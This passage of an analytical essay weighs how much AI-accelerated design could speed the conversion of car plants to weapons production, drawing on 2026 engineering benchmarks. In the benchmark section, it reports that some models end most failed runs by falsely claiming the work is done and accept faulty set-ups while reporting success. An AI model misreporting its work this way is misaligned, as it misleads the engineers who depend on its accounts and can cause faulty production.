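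These changes are simple, but the project has been slow. The French procurement agency contacted Renault in July 2024, and in October 2026, 27 months later, the company was still waiting for orders and for its drone lines to start. In the table, design and tooling together take 18 months. Serious work may have begun later than July 2024, since *French carmaker Renault to produce long-range drones for French forces* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that a Renault executive said in January 2026 that the ministry had made contact "a few months ago". Renault did not reach agreements with the two drone makers until 2026. Faster design would not have shortened the wait for partners and orders.

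Another French project is meant to move much faster. In June the drone maker Delair and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler agreed to set up a line that would make about 100 drones a day by November, according to *France’s drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor* (Loeve and Guillaume, 2026). That schedule leaves about five months to set up the line, close to the six months listed in the table for tooling a redesigned weapon.

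### What AI can do in mechanical engineering

In tests published in 2026, AI improved single parts very well, designed working mechanisms about half the time, and often failed when a job required several engineering programs.

The best result for a single part comes from medicine. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. The metal strains most at the bends in the mesh, and the AI had to reduce that strain without making the opened stent narrower or using more metal. It could change about 1,650 values in the computer-aided design (CAD) model. After each simulation, it analysed the results with its own code and proposed new shapes. With 15 simulations of about two hours each, it cut the strain measure by 32 percent, for $19 in model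 fees. Tosca, an established industrial program for improving shapes, cut it by about 10 percent with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving.

Starostina and colleagues still had a person set up the simulation and define which dimensions the AI could change, because weaker models accept a faulty set-up and then report success.

Designing a mechanism is harder, because the parts have to work together. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked four leading models to design 46 mechanisms, including clamps, locks, alarm clocks and coin sorters, and tested the results in a physics simulator. Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per mechanism. Together they solved 34, but the best of the four, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex. In a fifth set of runs, Grok 4.6 had up to eight attempts, could consult its earlier ones,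 and solved 36. Repeated attempts therefore make up for some lack of skill, and an AI can make far more of them than a human team.

A converted plant also has to plan how it will make each part. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI agent that turns a CAD model into instructions for a milling machine, choosing the cutters, the order of the cuts and the sides to cut from. In simulated machining of 100 parts, it brought 97.4 percent of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra that wrote its own geometry code reached 94.3 percent. But MillBill's ordinary geometric software reached 97.0 percent without any language model, so the AI added only 0.4 percentage points. A real part with 2.6 percent of its surface out of tolerance might still be scrap. A weapons maker can run MillBill's model on its own computers without sending its drawings elsewhere.

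The results look much worse in *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on tasks in 26 professional engineering programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.7 points out of 100. No model scored above 12.5 in computer-aided manufacturing, which *MillBill* also tests. However, the two tests measure different things. *EngiWorld* gave no credit for a manufacturing file that failed any check, whereas *MillBill* reports an average over the whole surface and leaves the geometry to purpose-built software. Newer models have also overtaken the ones *EngiWorld* tested.

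Tasks that passed through several programs were the hardest, with only 6 of 168 attempts succeeding. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when it moved between programs. Four of the tasks also had a version that let the agents choose their own software and methods. The agents succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts at that version and in none of 28 at the original. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the connections between programs, which a factory could replace, rather than from the engineering.

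AI models are better at altering a design than creating one. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 on 300 parts, asking each model to create every part from a description and to edit an existing version. Models succeeded at only the edit in 1,071 cases and at only the new part in 231. Of the new parts that were valid solid shapes, 58.1 percent broke at least one engineering requirement. These results favour adapting a weapon that already works, as the more successful wartime redesigners did.

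Present models also tend to call faulty work finished. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, ended 87 percent of its failed runs by claiming the work was done. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) lists wrong units, arithmetic mistakes and confident answers without evidence among the typical errors of AI agents. A factory that trusted such an agent could cut a full set of dies to the wrong size. Engineers are responding by having conventional software check the AI's work at every step. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Berger, Usama and colleagues, including engineers from the truck maker MAN, proposes this approach.

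### Why software has advanced faster

AI has progressed further in programming than in mechanical design, largely because a computer can check a program quickly and cheaply. If each check takes a minute, an agent can make 1,440 attempts a day. The stent simulation takes about two hours, so an agent could make 12. A more detailed simulation of the same stent takes 17 to 39 hours, so an agent running one at a time would get about one result a day. A flight test may need weeks of preparation. More computers allow more simulations at once, but the number of test ranges limits how many flight tests a military can run.

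A program that passes its tests is a finished product, but someone still has to make the part that a CAD model describes. Forethought adds that office and computer work produces far more data than physical work on how people do it. An AI can learn from millions of corrected programs, but few companies have recorded how a toolmaker adjusts a die that tears the metal.

An agent also learns more from a failure when it can find out the cause. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra solved one mechanism with only a list of requirements, eight with a simulator as well, and 22 when the system tested each required function and reported what had gone wrong. Grok solved 19 with full reports but eight when it learned only whether its design had passed. Physical trials can be as uninformative as a pass-or-fail result. If a missile breaks up in flight, engineers may spend months working out which part failed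 first.

### How far simulation can replace physical trials

Simulation works best where engineers understand the physics and know the conditions, such as the stress in a metal bracket under a given load. It is less reliable where surfaces rub, catch or separate. All four models in Zhang and colleagues' main test did worst on mechanisms that depended on such contact. Zhang and colleagues also warn that friction, loose tolerances, misaligned parts and variation in materials can decide whether a real mechanism slides or jams. Yadav (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI-generated robot parts in *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics*. A converted factory would be especially prone to this problem, because inexperienced workers and newly adjusted machines produce more variation.

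The stent shows how a simulated gain can shrink. One of the AI's earlier designs reduced strain by 25 percent in the quick simulation used for the design work, but by only 14 percent in the more detailed model, which also covered crimping the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal. A physical test could reduce the gain further. The design was still better than the original, but an engineer who removed metal based on the 25 percent figure would have made the part too weak.

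An accurate physics simulation can still miss a fault if nobody runs the right test. When Astra designed an alarm clock without the full testing system, it checked the timekeeping and the striker separately but never ran the whole sequence of setting, sounding and stopping the alarm. In the finished design, one of the wheels collided with the alarm lever. Simulation also can't reveal a change that was left out of the model. An otherwise perfect model of the He 162's wing would not have revealed the bad glue if it had been based on the usual glue.

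Even so, simulation can shorten qualification by reducing the number of times a weapon fails. Suppose the 12 months for the redesigned weapon consist of three four-month rounds, because the design fails twice and needs changes. If simulation found those faults beforehand, the weapon would pass in the first round, which would save eight months and cut its total from 25.2 months to 17.2. AI could run thousands of simulated trials with slightly different materials, temperatures and assembly errors, which human engineers rarely have time to do. AI could not shorten a test such as storing a motor for months to see how the propellant ages.

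On the other hand, the table may exaggerate how much of the design work AI can speed up. If engineers spend half of the 12 months building and flying prototypes, and AI makes only the other half ten times faster, design takes 6.6 months and the total rises to 30.6. The lead over plain conversion is then only three months, the same as without AI. Forethought expects this kind of limit in some technologies, where progress may not speed up until there is more equipment for experiments. A government that wants fast redesign should therefore expand its workshops and test ranges before the AI arrives.

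### Using the same ability elsewhere

Superhuman engineers could work on the factory instead of the weapon. The next table uses the same illustrative months to compare a tenfold speed-up in design with a one-third cut in the time for each of the other steps.

| Improvement | Months saved, new plant | Months saved, converted plant, existing weapon | Months saved, converted plant, redesigned weapon |
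|---|---|---|---|
| Design ten times faster | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Construction, machines and tooling cut by a third | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Qualification cut by a third | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ramp-up cut by a third | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All four | 20.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 |

For a new plant, cutting construction time by a third saves more time than designing ten times faster. AI could shorten construction by planning the building work, spotting delivery delays early and laying out the factory so that crews can install machines before the roof is finished. For a plant converted to make an existing weapon, cutting the wait for machines and tooling by a third saves almost as much time as designing ten times faster. AI can design the dies and fixtures and write the programs for cutting them, but toolmakers still have to cut, harden and adjust the steel.

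Guiding unskilled workers would mainly shorten ramp-up. Forethought's tenfold estimate, if right, would matter far more than anything in the table, but there is more direct evidence for AI that runs the machines. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, used AI agents to write production sequences in advance and operate factory modules. The agents diagnosed faults without being specifically programmed to do so. This would be most useful in the first months of production, when new lines tend to stop for unforeseen reasons.

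The maker of a bottleneck part could increase output without a new factory by raising its yield, the share of parts that pass inspection. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company casts 800 rocket motors a year and 600 pass, a yield of 75 percent. If AI found the causes of most defects and raised the yield to 95 percent, 760 would pass, and the country could complete 27 percent more missiles, provided it had enough of the other parts. A plant that already rejects few parts would gain little. The maker could start at once with its existing workers and machines, though it might need approval for a changed process.

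The best use of superhuman design depends on the weapon. Redesign offers the most for cheap drones and cruise missiles, which can give up some performance. A Patriot interceptor can't, so better yields and faster construction at the companies that make its motors and seekers look more promising. A government could run many copies of the same AI, so it would not have to choose between these uses as it does with human engineers. The projects would still compete for toolmakers, test ranges and machine shops.

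If AI made all four improvements at once, the totals would be 30.6 months for the new plant, 22.6 for plain conversion and 17.2 for the redesigned weapon. Redesign would still be the fastest, but it would save 5.4 months over plain conversion instead of 8.4. Redesigning a weapon to fit an old factory saves less time as AI gets better at the physical work of setting up a factory.

### Whether AI would need the old factories

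Taken further, this argument implies that a sufficiently capable AI would have no use for old car plants. It could design new machines from scratch and build factories to suit them, instead of fitting its designs to a 20-year-old press. Forethought expects large gains once designers stop making equipment for human workers. It also describes a later stage of very small machines, which can build faster because of their size, and thinks the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. At that speed, it would not be worth spending a year converting a car plant.

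But the first of the new machines must come from existing industry. Forethought itself expects that after someone develops a perfect humanoid robot, companies will need years to make millions of them. It estimates that robot numbers will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the early doublings take about a year each, as Forethought tentatively suggests, the growth rate will take about one to five years to double. During that time most of the world's machine tools will still be in factories built for other purposes.

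Whether conversion is worthwhile depends on the length of this interval. In the first table, with design ten times faster, the redesigned weapon begins production after about 19 months and reaches full output after 25. If AI-built factories could outproduce the old ones within two years, a government would do better to have its toolmakers work on the new factories. If they took five years, a converted plant would have nearly three years at full output first. Nobody can predict the interval well, and a country that expects war within two years can't wait to find out. Conversion that relies on general-purpose machines is the safer choice because those machines, unlike a set of missile dies, could later help equip the new factories.

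### Frequent redesign and fixed tooling

Very fast design makes it tempting to keep changing the weapon. If each design took 1.2 months, engineers could produce ten new versions a year, each a little better or harder to jam. The factory could not keep up if every version needed new dies. Changes to the B-24 caused this trouble at Willow Run even at the speed of human engineers.

Frequent redesign reduces the number of weapons a plant can make. Suppose the plant makes the new tooling while still producing the old version, so that it loses output only during the six-month ramp-up, when it averages half its full rate. It would then make 92 percent of its full output if it changed the weapon every three years, 75 percent if it changed every year, and 50 percent if it changed every six months. A yearly redesign would therefore have to make the weapons a third more effective on average just to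 make up for the lost output, before counting the cost of tooling and qualification.

Flexible machines reduce this loss. Robots that once did a single job can now switch to another with a change of code, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026). Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, took robots that had fitted home buttons to iPhones and used them to install microchips. The Economist expects such robots to make smaller factories without long assembly lines more practical. An agent like MillBill could also rewrite a milling machine's instructions for each new version of a part. But when General Motors tried to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, with robots alone in the 1980s, the robots could not tell one car model from another, and the company eventually closed the plant.

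Flexible production is usually slower, because a milling machine takes much longer to cut a part than a press takes to stamp one. A weapon that is easy to mass-produce can be harder to change. Renault's clips and plastic parts save time on the line, but making them in quantity usually requires moulds, and each new shape then needs a new mould. A screw fits any drone with the right hole, so designers who expect to change a drone every few months might do better to keep some of the screws.
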